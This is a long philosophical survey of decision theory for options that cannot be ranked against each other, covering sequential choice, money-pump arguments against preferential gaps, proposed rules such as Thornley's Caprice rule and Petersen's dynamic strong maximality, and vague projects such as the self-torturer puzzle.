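Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference fails in other cases. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You know you won't be indifferent between them once the coin has landed, but you should be indifferent now. Anyone who says we may defer to a future lack of preference but not to a future lack of indifference has to explain why.

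Another argument is that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, and R can't give the agent an outcome it prefers to what L would have given. Miriam Schoenfield has defended a version of this in terms of value. Francis and Gustafsson think the argument proves too much. If a state in which the outcomes are unranked counts for neither side, then a gamble that is better in one state and unranked in all the others should be better overall. But consider three gambles with three equally likely states:

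| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 has a better outcome than G2 in state 1, and their outcomes are unranked in the other two states. The same is true of G2 and G3 with state 2, and of G3 and G1 with state 3. If an agent must prefer a gamble that is better in some states and worse in none, the agent prefers G1 to G2, G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, although all three offer the same chances of A+, A and B. Ryan Doody avoids this circle by holding only that an agent *may* choose such a gamble, not that the agent must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson think that Doody's reasons for the permission also support the requirement.

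They would rather look at what makes the outcomes good. Suppose A is a better-paid career in law, B is a more fulfilling career as a poet, and each "plus" is an extra dollar of salary. Across the two ways the coin can land, L and R offer the same chances of fulfilment, but R pays more, so nothing the agent cares about favours L overall. This seems right if pay and fulfilment contribute separately to a career's value, but comparing them one at a time may miss something if that value depends on how they combine.

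It also matters why A and B are unranked. If it is only vague which is better, every sharpening ranks them. If R then gave nothing better in either state, A would be at least as good as B+, and B at least as good as A+. But B+ is better than B, so A would be better than A+, which is impossible. So on Broome's view, it is determinate that R gives a better outcome in at least one state, but indeterminate which. The argument from outcomes is a threat only if the options are incomparable or on a par.

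### Swapping heads and tails

People who believe in hard incommensurateness need another reason to prefer R. Rabinowicz offers one in the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He assumes that swapping the outcomes of two equally likely states doesn't change a gamble's value, a principle he calls *Switch*. Let L* be L with its outcomes swapped, so that it gives B on heads and A on tails. Switch implies that L and L* are equally good. R gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails, so it is better than L* in both states, and therefore better than L.

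Someone could object that L* and L don't really have the same outcomes. Someone who gets B after choosing L* could have had B+ by choosing R, which might make B worse to live with. Rabinowicz answers by adding a fourth gamble, which gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails. With this gamble available, whoever chooses L could also have had something better in each state, so L and L* are alike in this respect.

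Switch applies only if heads and tails are equally likely. Some philosophers, including Bales, have found it unsatisfactory that even a slight bias in the coin makes the argument stop working. Rabinowicz accepts the limit because he thinks R and L may well be unranked if the bias is large. The weights example supports his view. R is better than L at every weight as long as the chance of heads is between 18.75% and 81.25%. If the improvements were 0.01 points instead of 0.5, the chance of heads would have to be between about 49.4% and 50.6%.

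Defenders of Statewise Maximality can reject Switch. L and L* give unranked outcomes however the coin lands, so why not say that L and L* are unranked too? Francis and Gustafsson try to answer this using only choices where one outcome is clearly worse. Suppose an apple and an orange are unranked, and eating poison is worse than either in every way. The agent should not care whether it gets the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round, and the same goes for the orange and the poison. Now consider four gambles with three equally likely states:

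| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | apple | orange | poison |
| G2 | poison | orange | apple |
| G3 | orange | poison | apple |
| G4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between the poison and one of the fruits. If the agent is indifferent to every such swap, it is indifferent between G1 and G4. Both give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. Elsewhere they differ only by a swap between the apple and the orange, so the agent must be indifferent to that swap too.

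The argument relies on transitivity and on the *sure-thing principle*, which lets us ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Some people reject the sure-thing principle for reasons unrelated to unranked options. But anyone who accepts both principles and still keeps L and L* unranked must care which side of a coin brings the poison. It is harder to believe that the side matters than that R is better than L.

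### Compromises again

If the sharpenings also assign values to gambles, the compromise C looks worse. A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 6 at every weight, while C is worth only 5.9, so maximality forbids C whenever the agent can toss a coin. Bertha can also do much better than Both by gambling. A 90% chance of Before and a 10% chance of After has an expected value of $190 on one sharpening and $90 on the other, compared with $100.02 and $50.01 for Both.

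Francis and Gustafsson defend preferring the coin toss to C even when neither A nor B is determinately better than C. This pattern may seem odd, but they support it with a job offer. One package pays $160,000 and includes 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an equal chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holiday at steady rates should take the certain package, even if it is unranked against either package in the gamble.

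The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, generalises this point. Suppose there are finitely many basic options, the agent can mix them in any proportions, and the set of sharpenings is closed, bounded and convex. If an option isn't best on any sharpening, then a single mixture beats it on all of them. Maximality and admissibility then agree, so they differ over C only if the agent can't randomise or has a reason not to value gambles by their averages.

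## Can an agent with unranked options be led step by step to a worse outcome?

The rules in the previous section cover a single choice. Broome asks what happens when Sartre's student has to choose twice. On the first day he can stay with his mother or leave for England by a reasonably safe route, and he stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one rather than stay. If both journeys are unranked against staying, neither choice is determinately worse than the alternative he has that day. Yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one. If he had faced all three options at once, choosing the dangerous route would clearly have been a mistake.

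### Where does the student go wrong?

Believers in hard incommensurateness think each of the two choices is definitely permissible, so they struggle to say what the student did wrong. Broome once thought that the student does nothing wrong but has some protection, because choosing to stay gives him an intention to stay, and intentions tend to persist. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. But the student can think about it overnight, and then nothing stops him from leaving.

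Chang's idea of commitment suggests another answer. If the student commits himself to his mother on the first day, leaving on the second may be a mistake. But his commitment may be too weak to settle the choice, and if he merely drifts into staying, he hasn't made a commitment.

On Rabinowicz's view, there is a fault. The student may prefer staying to the safe route, or prefer the dangerous route to staying, but not both. He has to prefer the safe route to the dangerous one, so the three preferences would form a cycle. Broome asks why cycles are forbidden. The usual reason is that they can lead people through a series of choices to a bad outcome, but that is what we were trying to explain. Rabinowicz also suggests that preferring one thing to another is favouring it to a higher degree, so nobody can have cyclic preferences at any one time. But then, if the student chose as he preferred, he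 must have changed his mind overnight, which can be rational.

Broome's own answer relies on vagueness. As we saw, on every sharpening that ranks all three options, either the safe route is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous route. Broome assumes that the student ought to choose whichever option is better. It is therefore determinate that one of the student's two choices was wrong, but usually indeterminate which one. If the safe route was close to being better than staying, most of the fault lies in the first choice.

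Elson thinks the first choice should then constrain the second. If the student ought not to make both choices, and can't undo the first, it seems he ought not to make the second. Broome replies with a case where both routes are definitely better than staying. There too, the student ought not to refuse the safe route and then take the dangerous one. But once he has wrongly refused the safe route, he should take the dangerous one, because it is still better than staying. So the requirement not to make both choices can stop applying once he has made the first.

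Broome's account explains the mistake but does not prevent it. On the second day, the student is as free to take the dangerous route as if he had never been able to take a safe one.

### Two money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, although it finds each trade acceptable. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a dean offering three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the assistant post to the full one for the money, the associate post to the assistant one for the prestige, and the full post to the associate one, also for the prestige. After paying $20 for each of three swaps, the candidate is back with the original contract and has lost $60.

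Gustafsson thinks that such a loss reveals irrational preferences only if the agent knew in advance what the offers would be, because anyone can lose to somebody who knows more. An agent with foresight can avoid a loss from the dean's three offers by stopping early, but Gustafsson shows that other series of offers lead an agent with cyclic preferences to a loss even with foresight.

An agent has a *preferential gap* between A and B if it has no preference between them, and still has none when one of them gets slightly better or worse. Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, A− is slightly worse, and the agent has no preference between either of them and B. The agent starts with A.

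| Pump | First offer | Second offer, if the agent accepts the first | How the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | swap A for B | swap B for A− | it accepts both, and could have kept A |
| Single-sweetening | swap A for B | swap B for A+ | it refuses the first, and could have had A+ |

The student's choices follow the single-souring pattern, with the safe route as A, staying as B and the dangerous route as A−.

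Neither pump forces the agent to lose. In the single-souring pump, the agent may refuse the first swap, or accept it and stop at B. The exploiter might then have swapped B for A without making a profit.

### From gaps to a forced loss

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that reason requires complete preferences. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. He also assumes that if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. He applies this to the single-souring pump:

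1. An agent that accepts both swaps acts irrationally. If its beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the swaps was irrational.
2. The second swap wasn't. By then A was gone, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. This step relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters to whether a choice is rational.
3. So the first swap was irrational, at least for an agent that goes on to make the second.
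4. Whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even for an agent that will stop at B.

An agent with a gap should therefore refuse to give up A for B when it knows it will then be offered A−. Refusing protects it from the single-souring pump but exposes it to a longer series of offers. Let A−− be slightly worse than A−, and B− slightly worse than B, and suppose every version of A is still unranked against every version of B. The agent again starts with A.

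| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it gets A− and the offers end | it moves to offer 2 |
| 2 | it gets A−− and the offers end | it moves to offer 3 |
| 3 | it gets B and the offers end | it moves to offer 4 |
| 4 | it gets B− | it keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards from offer 4, where it could choose either A or B− because they are unranked. Refusing offer 3 might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B. Following the precaution, it would take B. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between A−− and B, and the agent could again choose either. So refusing offer 1 might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything it prefers to A−. The agent therefore accepts A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

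Gustafsson thinks that whether preferences are rational should not depend on which situations an agent happens to meet, so it doesn't matter to him that nobody is likely to receive these four offers.

The weak point of the argument is the precaution. The agent could refuse all four offers and keep A, or wait for B and take it, without going against any of its preferences. Step 4 seems especially hard to accept if the agent is certain that it would stop at B. Gustafsson admits that this may look puzzling. He suspects that people who object are assuming it would be irrational for an agent to depart later from a settled way of breaking ties. Separability rules out that assumption, so his argument depends largely on separability, which he defends later in the book.

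The argument also applies only to real gaps in an agent's preferences. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the standard money pump for transitivity works against agents whose preferences are complete but indeterminate, but fails if incomplete preferences can be rational. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C. If its preferences are complete, it must either prefer C to A or be indifferent between them. An exploiter can presumably profit in both cases, even if it is indeterminate which one holds. If the agent has a gap between A and C, neither case holds.

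This distinction helps Broome. If every sharpening of an agent's preferences is complete, the agent satisfies completeness, and the four offers are no objection to its preferences. If it swaps A for B and then B for A−, the mistake is in one of the swaps, not in its preferences, as Broome concludes about the student. People who believe in incomparability or parity still need an answer to Gustafsson.

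### Refusing every swap that isn't an improvement

The simplest defence is to swap only for something you prefer to what you have. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed this rule for agents that behave like a committee whose members can each veto a trade. The committee never gives up A for B, so it can't end up with A−.

But the rule fails in the single-sweetening pump, where the agent has to accept B before it can get A+. The rule also makes the result depend on where the agent starts. With only A and B on offer, two agents with identical goals each keep whichever option they started with.

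Wentworth later decided that this drawback is serious, and he and David Lorell illustrate it with a pizza they have to share. They swap toppings only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and can get pepperoni only by first swapping to anchovy, John vetoes that swap, and David would have vetoed the swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

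### Looking back and looking ahead

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the mathematical results people cite as coherence theorems shows that an agent must have a complete ranking or lose out. He is replying to claims like one in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, where a speaker takes these theorems to mean that a system is acting like an agent if nobody can pump resources out of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, identifies the preferences that a single utility function can represent. It doesn't show that an agent without a complete ranking will choose badly. Showing that requires a money-pump argument, which depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

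Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has given up A for B, it refuses to swap B for A−, which it likes less than A. It can follow this rule without changing its preferences or acting against them, because it has no preference between B and A−.

Thornley later extended this idea to look ahead as well as back, and called the result the *Caprice rule*. The agent compares the results of whole sequences of trades. It rules out a sequence if another available sequence has a result at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest.

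In the single-souring pump, the possible results are A, B and A−, and the agent rules out only A−. In the single-sweetening pump, they are A, B and A+, so the agent rules out A and must accept the first swap. It can then stop at B or go on to A+. In Gustafsson's series of four offers, the agent ends with A or B.

Williams's rule of the same name applies to one-off choices and permits only options that are best on some sharpening. Thornley's rule forbids only results that another available result beats in this way, so it would allow the compromise C = (5.9, 5.9), which Williams's rule forbids.

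In an online exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson appeals again to separability. He objects that the agent has no reason to refuse A− at the second offer, because A− is not worse than anything still available and it should no longer matter to the agent that it could once have had A. Thornley replies that an agent with gaps gives up very little by following a plan. An agent with cyclic preferences can also avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan, but at some point it must choose an option it likes less than another it could have. An agent with gaps only has to use the past to choose between options it doesn't rank.

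Gustafsson can accept that this is a good habit and still deny that reason requires it. His argument needs only that taking A− at the second offer would not be irrational. But an agent with the habit never takes A−, so its gaps don't lead it to a worse outcome, whether or not they are irrational.

### What if the agent doesn't know which offers are coming?

Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know what trades they will be offered later. Even an agent that plans carefully may not know whether accepting B will give it a chance to get A+.

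Thornley replies by treating the first choice as one between A and a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second offer will come, and the agent would certainly accept it. Giving up A then leads to an equal chance of A+ and B. In the earlier example, where the weight w on the first criterion runs from 0.4 to 0.6, this lottery is worth 6.25 at every weight, while A = (8, 4) is worth between 5.6 and 6.4, depending on w. The two are unranked, so an agent that keeps A has not passed up anything it prefers.

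The lottery gives either something better than A or something unranked against it, but that doesn't mean the agent should always take it, because an unranked result can still count against the lottery. If the weight is 0.6, for example, B is worth 0.8 less than A, while A+ is worth only 0.5 more. Thornley also points out that a principle telling agents to always take such lotteries leads to cyclic preferences, much like the principle about gambles that Francis and Gustafsson reject.

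If the agent doesn't know that A+ might become available, it can still miss out on it. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The loss comes from ignorance, and an agent with complete preferences can lose in the same way.

### Petersen's conditions

Sami Petersen has proved theorems that formalise a defence of this kind. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, but they must not contain a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and the last is strictly better than the first. Under Petersen's rule, *dynamic strong maximality*, at each point the agent first discards every plan to which it prefers another available plan, along with any plan exactly as good as a discarded one. It then breaks ties by discarding any remaining plan that, at an earlier point, was a worse choice than another remaining plan.

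At the second offer of the single-souring pump, the first part of the rule excludes neither B nor A−. But while A was still available, a plan ending in B was acceptable and a plan ending in A− was not, so the agent keeps B.

Petersen proves that if the agent knows all its future options, a plan it accepts now will stay acceptable as it goes along, and it will accept later only what it would have accepted at the start. The agent therefore avoids both pumps. The result extends to uncertain events if the agent's preferences are stable and the probability of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent reasons backwards from its own future choices, the result holds without this condition on probabilities.

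These theorems show that an agent can have gaps in its ranking without choosing plans that are worse according to its own preferences. They don't refute Gustafsson's claim that reason requires completeness, because the rule takes account of options that the agent can no longer reach, and he thinks a rational agent should ignore these. The theorems also assume that the agent can compare all its plans. Petersen places no limit on how complicated the choices may be, but an agent that can't work through them all might still find it easier to adopt a complete ranking in advance.

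### Would the agent choose to complete its ranking?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can gain by removing the gaps in its preferences. In the pizza example, John could agree not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy if David agrees not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. This might be a bad deal for David if there are many more chances to make the second swap. So the two let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, and set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer.

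A single agent could do the same by changing its own preferences. It needs only to prefer one option to another and to have a third that it ranks against neither. Raz's small-improvement test identifies gaps by this pattern, so the argument applies to every preferential gap. Wentworth and Lorell show that, for a finite set of options, a utility function can represent any acyclic preferences without this pattern by treating the remaining unranked pairs as ties. They conclude that agents with gaps will tend to turn themselves into utility maximisers.

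The representation result is proved, but the prediction that agents will complete their preferences is a conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as informal and list some of its limits. For instance, John and David must have the same beliefs about which trades are coming. They are also oddly short-sighted, because they consider the future when making the contract but not when trading.

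Thornley uses this last point. A far-sighted agent that follows the Caprice rule already accepts B on the way to A+, so a contract would gain it nothing. A short-sighted agent doesn't foresee what a contract would gain it, so it has no reason to make one. The argument works only if something far-sighted, such as a designer, sets a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Wentworth and Lorell accept this condition, and suggest that evolution or AI training could also set the preferences. Thornley replies that human designers could choose to leave the gaps in an agent's preferences, though training might make this difficult.

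Even a far-sighted designer may have nothing to gain. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B and picks A with probability p. There is a 50% chance that B would have led to A+ and a 50% chance that A would have led to B+, but the agent doesn't look far enough ahead to see either. It misses an improvement with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Making the agent always choose A, or always choose B, doesn't help. The designer must expect one kind of opportunity to be more common than the other. Wentworth thinks that examples like this one depend on very small sets of possible trades, and that the advantages of a complete ranking would reappear in a larger world, but nobody in the exchange proves this.

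Perhaps more importantly, Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap between A and B has no reason to protect that gap. An agent that prefers A to B usually has a reason to protect its preference, because it would not want to become an agent that chooses B. But if an agent with a gap came to prefer A, it would choose A, which is no worse than B according to the preferences it has now. So even if nothing pushes the agent to complete its ranking, its goal may give it no reason to resist doing so. Thornley regards this as a serious problem for training AI systems to have gaps.

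### Do remembered choices add up to a ranking?

An agent that remembers what it has turned down could also end up acting as if its ranking were complete. Suppose it gives up A+ for B and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A. Because it remembers A+, it refuses, and from then on it always keeps B rather than take A, as if it preferred B. The more options it turns down, the more often this will happen. Thornley estimates that the agent will behave as if its preferences were complete once it has, for every pair of options it doesn't rank, turned down something it prefers to one of the two. This could take a very long time, or never happen.

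Critics reply that we couldn't tell an agent with unranked options from a maximiser, because if it ends up with A, we can always say that it liked A best. Petersen grants that a single series of choices can always be explained this way, but argues that such explanations lead to bad predictions. Suppose an agent choosing from A, A+ and B sometimes takes A+ and sometimes B, but never A. To give it a complete ranking, we might say that it is indifferent between A+ and B. If we let it choose from A+, B and B+, this ranking implies that it will certainly take B+, because B+ is better than B and therefore better than A+. An agent that doesn't rank A+ against B+ might still take A+.

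For Petersen, what matters is which plans the agent finds acceptable before it chooses. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule is five metres from hay in one direction and five metres from water in another. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay to water. Wentworth answers that an agent's later behaviour may be what we care about, and that Petersen's rule seems only to make the agent complete its ranking at the start instead of later. The second point overstates how much the rule settles, because the agent may switch between plans leading to A and to B while both are still open and acceptable. But in the single-sweetening pump, the rule still makes the agent give up A for B, although it has no preference between them, because keeping A would mean missing A+.

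Petersen gives a conceptual argument, but not a proof, that gaps survive when the agent knows all its possible choices in advance. For choices the agent never foresaw, there are proofs, though they leave out chance events. If these choices involve only outcomes that were already available, the gaps between the outcomes the agent found acceptable remain. If they introduce new outcomes, some gaps may close in practice. But if the outcomes fall into separate classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none from different classes, the choice between the best outcomes of each class stays open however many choices the agent has faced.

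This guarantee requires comparability to be transitive, and for many goals it isn't. In the weights example, the agent can compare A with A++ = (9, 5), and A++ with B, but not A with B. The options don't fall into separate classes, so Petersen's limit doesn't apply. The same is true of Sartre's student if a sufficiently easy journey would make leaving better than staying.

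## Can an end with no sharp point of completion guide action?

Unlike Sartre's student, who could settle whether to stay or leave in a single decision, someone writing a good book makes thousands of decisions, none of which settles whether the book gets written. Reading one more newspaper article won't stop the author from finishing, but an author who always reads one more will never write the book. It is also vague how good the book must be and how long it may take. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), call ends like this *vague projects*. They think most human ends are of this kind and that the standard theory of choice cannot accommodate them.

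### The self-torturer

Their main example comes from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A woman agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through her body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000. She can never turn it back down, though each week she may briefly try all the settings before deciding. She can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. But at 1,000 she will be in constant pain for the rest of her life, and she would give back all $10 million to have the device switched off.

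Her preferences seem ordinary. She prefers each setting to the one below it, because it feels the same and pays more. She also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Together these preferences form a cycle, like those that expose an agent to money pumps. If she always takes the option she prefers that week, she ends up at setting 1,000. No utility function can represent such preferences, so the standard theory counts them as irrational, but it is hard to see which of them she should give up.

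Perhaps the steps can't all be imperceptible. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy point out that if she tried every setting many times and described how it felt, her descriptions would have to change somewhere. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time, which would be evidence that the second hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now. They add that the puzzle remains even if she can barely feel each increase, since $10,000 could easily be worth slightly more pain.

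They also describe a smoker who gets the same pleasure from every cigarette and runs the same small, independent risk of cancer each time. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, someone who smokes a pack a day for 27 years has about an 86% chance of getting cancer. Every choice the smoker faces is the same, so on the standard theory a smoker with stable preferences should either always smoke or never smoke. Yet it seems reasonable to enjoy a few cigarettes and then quit.

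Tenenbaum and Raffman think a solution must treat a series of choices differently from a single choice. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at a setting where he would have stopped the device. Scientists offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept. Their principle of *non-segmentation* requires the self-torturer to stop before the last setting, but allows her to take any single step if it is the only one offered. Similarly, it would seem reasonable for someone who forgot every earlier step and expected no more to take each one, even if he ended up in agony.

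### Enough steps, but no particular one

On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, a vague project requires you to do enough over time to complete it acceptably, and permits you to work on it even when, considering only that moment, you would rather do something else. An author who puts down the newspaper to go back to work may later realise that reading another article would have made no difference to the project, but the decision was still reasonable.

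If you need milk and pass seven shops on the way home, you don't have to stop at any particular one of the first six, but if you have passed all six, you must stop at the seventh. Writing a book has no such last chance, so you can fail to write it without there being any moment at which you had to write and didn't. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this *top-down irrationality*, in which a pattern of action is irrational although none of the actions in it is.

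The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. The second permits her to refuse the money at any setting. But if she refused at 0, she would fail at the first, so she must use the permission later, while the pain is still acceptable. Barry's single injection is not part of a series that threatens his project of avoiding pain. That project therefore does not permit him to refuse, and he should take the money.

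### Tenenbaum's extended theory of rationality

Tenenbaum turned this solution into a general theory in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) and summarised it in *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023). Decision theory starts from preferences at a moment and derives what to choose at that moment, whereas Tenenbaum starts from actions that take time. The theory's main principle is that you should take sufficient means to your ends, which implies that you shouldn't pursue incompatible ends. Your ends are usually *indeterminate*, meaning they leave partly open what would count as achieving them.

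Suppose someone baking a cake stops to listen to the radio. At every moment, listening for another millisecond would do the cake no harm, and the baker would rather keep listening. But if the baker always does so, there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that the baker may stop listening before wanting to, and must do so at some point, though there is no last moment at which to stop. So the baker can be rational at each moment without being rational over the afternoon as a whole. Tenenbaum calls this the *nonsupervenience thesis*.

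The theory also gives a new role to *satisficing*, which means settling for something good enough when something better is available. People usually defend satisficing as a way to save effort. A homeowner who accepts $150,000 instead of waiting for a better offer avoids months of worry. But if a buyer offered a choice between $150,000 and $160,000, it would be silly to take the lower sum just because it was good enough.

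*Acting and satisficing* (2015) argues that satisficing, or aiming for an option that is good enough, is more than a shortcut when ends are indeterminate. Mary wants to sing and to train for a marathon, but she can't do as much as possible of both, so she settles for enough of each. There is then no greatest amount of singing that leaves her enough time to train, because one more millisecond would never make the difference. If so, even a person with unlimited time to calculate couldn't find the best combination, and could only aim for one that was good enough.

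Tenenbaum's theory doesn't allow people to choose a worse option for no reason. If you are building a house and nothing else is at stake, you should use bricks and not straw. If one hike is better than another for every end you have in hiking, you should take it. But when two ends conflict, the theory requires only that you revise at least one of them. For example, Mary could sing a lot and run a slow marathon, or train hard and sing occasionally. Neither choice is more instrumentally rational than the other.

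### Is the puzzle a sorites?

The claim that one more millisecond never makes the difference resembles the claim that one more pound never makes anyone rich. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that vague projects lead to sorites arguments and give us no reason to abandon maximising. In an example Elson borrows from Richard Tuck, a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones to guide him in the hills. One stone never makes the difference between a cairn and a smaller pile, so he always seems to have a reason to put off starting.

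In Elson's precise version of the case, a shepherd needs exactly 15 stones to build a cairn, which is worth 200 units to him. Moving each stone takes half an hour, during which he misses television worth 4 units to him. With ten hours until nightfall, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then start work, for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140. Maximising at each step gives this result, because waiting is better until the last moment at which he can still finish. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when he should start, but it is still false that he should always wait.

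Tenenbaum and Raffman had considered this objection and replied that the self-torturer is comparing each increase in pain with the money, not looking for the line between bearable and unbearable pain. Elson answers that this comparison can lead to a sorites too. In his model, each step brings 5 units of value from money, while the badness of the pain grows by about a third. Going from setting 9 to 10 adds about 4.3 units of pain, and going from 10 to 11 adds about 5.8, so she should stop at 10. If her values are vague, it is vague across a range of settings whether she has reached the peak. She may stop anywhere in that range, but if she stops outside it, she definitely fails to maximise value.

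The argument doesn't depend on this particular model. If u(n) is the total value of being at setting n, then

u(1000) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(1000) − u(999)].

The left side is negative because she prefers 0 to 1,000. At least one of the bracketed terms must therefore be negative, so at least one step leaves her worse off overall. On a supervaluationist view, it is determinately true that there is such a step, even if no particular step is determinately the bad one. Tenenbaum and Raffman can avoid this conclusion only by denying that her ends give each setting a value of this kind, which they do.

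Elson has to give up non-segmentation. If one step beyond the peak is not worth taking in the series, it is also not worth taking when it is the only step on offer. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, describes someone who knows that she is exactly at the best setting and gets a single chance to move up one setting for $10,000. Accepting may seem rational, because the extra pain seems insignificant and the money does not. A defender of maximising can reply that she will feel the extra pain for the rest of her life and that, by assumption, it outweighs the money.

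This reply is plausible if she can feel each step a little. If she can't, it is hard to see why she should ever refuse $10,000, since pain is bad only because of how it feels. Elson admits he has no answer to this version of the puzzle. His solution also doesn't help the smoker, for whom every cigarette brings the same harm and the same benefit, so there is no peak. He would have to argue that the pleasure of smoking wears off, or that it is irrational to want to smoke a little and then stop.

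### Graded ends

Chappell (2016), in *Do we have Vague Projects?*, doubts that the ends in these examples are vague at all. An author writing a book wants it to be better rather than worse, and to take less time rather than more, instead of aiming at some vague level of sufficient quality. A person who says they want a restful night really wants the night to be more restful rather than less, so losing a minute's sleep can matter even if the night still counts as restful. When someone describes a project with a vague word, Chappell suggests asking whether they care about the word or about the scale behind it. The one possible exception Chappell mentions is a child on a plane who wants to be inside a cloud, since it may be vague whether the plane was ever fully inside one.

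This seems right about sleep and pain. If the ends are graded, we can't assume that one more minute makes no difference, and small losses can add up to a large one. But Chappell allows that quality and time may not trade off at a precise rate. If they don't, the author may still have no exact point at which to stop. The indeterminacy is then in how much each end counts, as in the choice between the two charities. Tenenbaum also accepts that an end can be achieved more or less well, but argues that a series of gambles, like the smoker's, can create the same puzzle without any vague threshold.

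### Great, satisfactory and terrible settings

In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2015) thinks it is misleading to describe the puzzle as how a series of rational choices can leave someone with an option that serves her preferences worse than the one she started with. The self-torturer's preferences are cyclic, so wherever she stops, she will prefer some other setting. Ending up with a less preferred option therefore can't be her mistake.

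In *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, Andreou (2023) tries to explain the self-torturer's mistake without relying only on how she ranks the settings against each other. People also put options into categories such as terrible, satisfactory and great. Low settings might be satisfactory, middle settings great and high settings terrible, even though she prefers every setting to the one below it. Andreou thinks she should stop at a setting that is clearly in the best available category. This standard is stricter than Tenenbaum's, because stopping at setting 0 would be a mistake if it is satisfactory but setting 20 is great.

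Tenenbaum replies in *Rational Powers in Interaction* (2023) that a single end, such as having a good meal, can have such categories, but he doubts that anything determines how to classify combinations of pain and money. The self-torturer could revise her ends, aiming for a significant amount of money and no more than a little pain, and stop where she has both. If she revised them differently, she would stop somewhere else. Budolfson makes the opposite objection. If the settings get steadily better up to a peak and then steadily worse, this ranking explains why the ones near the peak are great, without any need for cyclic preferences. Andreou needs a basis for the categories that doesn't presuppose such a ranking.

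Andreou also questions whether someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. What people are doing at a given moment often extends beyond it. Someone who has just turned on the oven is already baking a cake, even if a fire then destroys the kitchen. Similarly, an author who reads one article after another may be frittering away her life, and so be irrational while reading, even though reading any one of the articles is fine. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life is more like killing someone, which you weren't doing if the person survives. If the author later gets down to work, she wasn't frittering her life away. Andreou could say instead that the author is neglecting her book, which may be true whatever she does later. But neglecting a book for an afternoon is not obviously irrational.

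### Plans she could have made

*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman say too little about when their permissions apply. They accept that you must stop typing if someone you love is in a burning building. But suppose a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation, and you could work on your article just as well at home. Staying at the office would be absurd, because leaving would greatly benefit your health without harming your article. This suggests that you should take an option that substantially advances one project if the alternative makes no appreciable difference to any. But that principle seems to require the self-torturer to take the money every time. Tenenbaum and Raffman could answer that once she has $3 million, another $10,000 makes little difference to whether she has *enough* money.

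White also considers the more common solution, that she should plan to stop at a certain setting and stick to the plan. This solution doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who never makes a plan and goes all the way to 1,000. White's own rule is that she may move up a setting only if that step could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not she made one.

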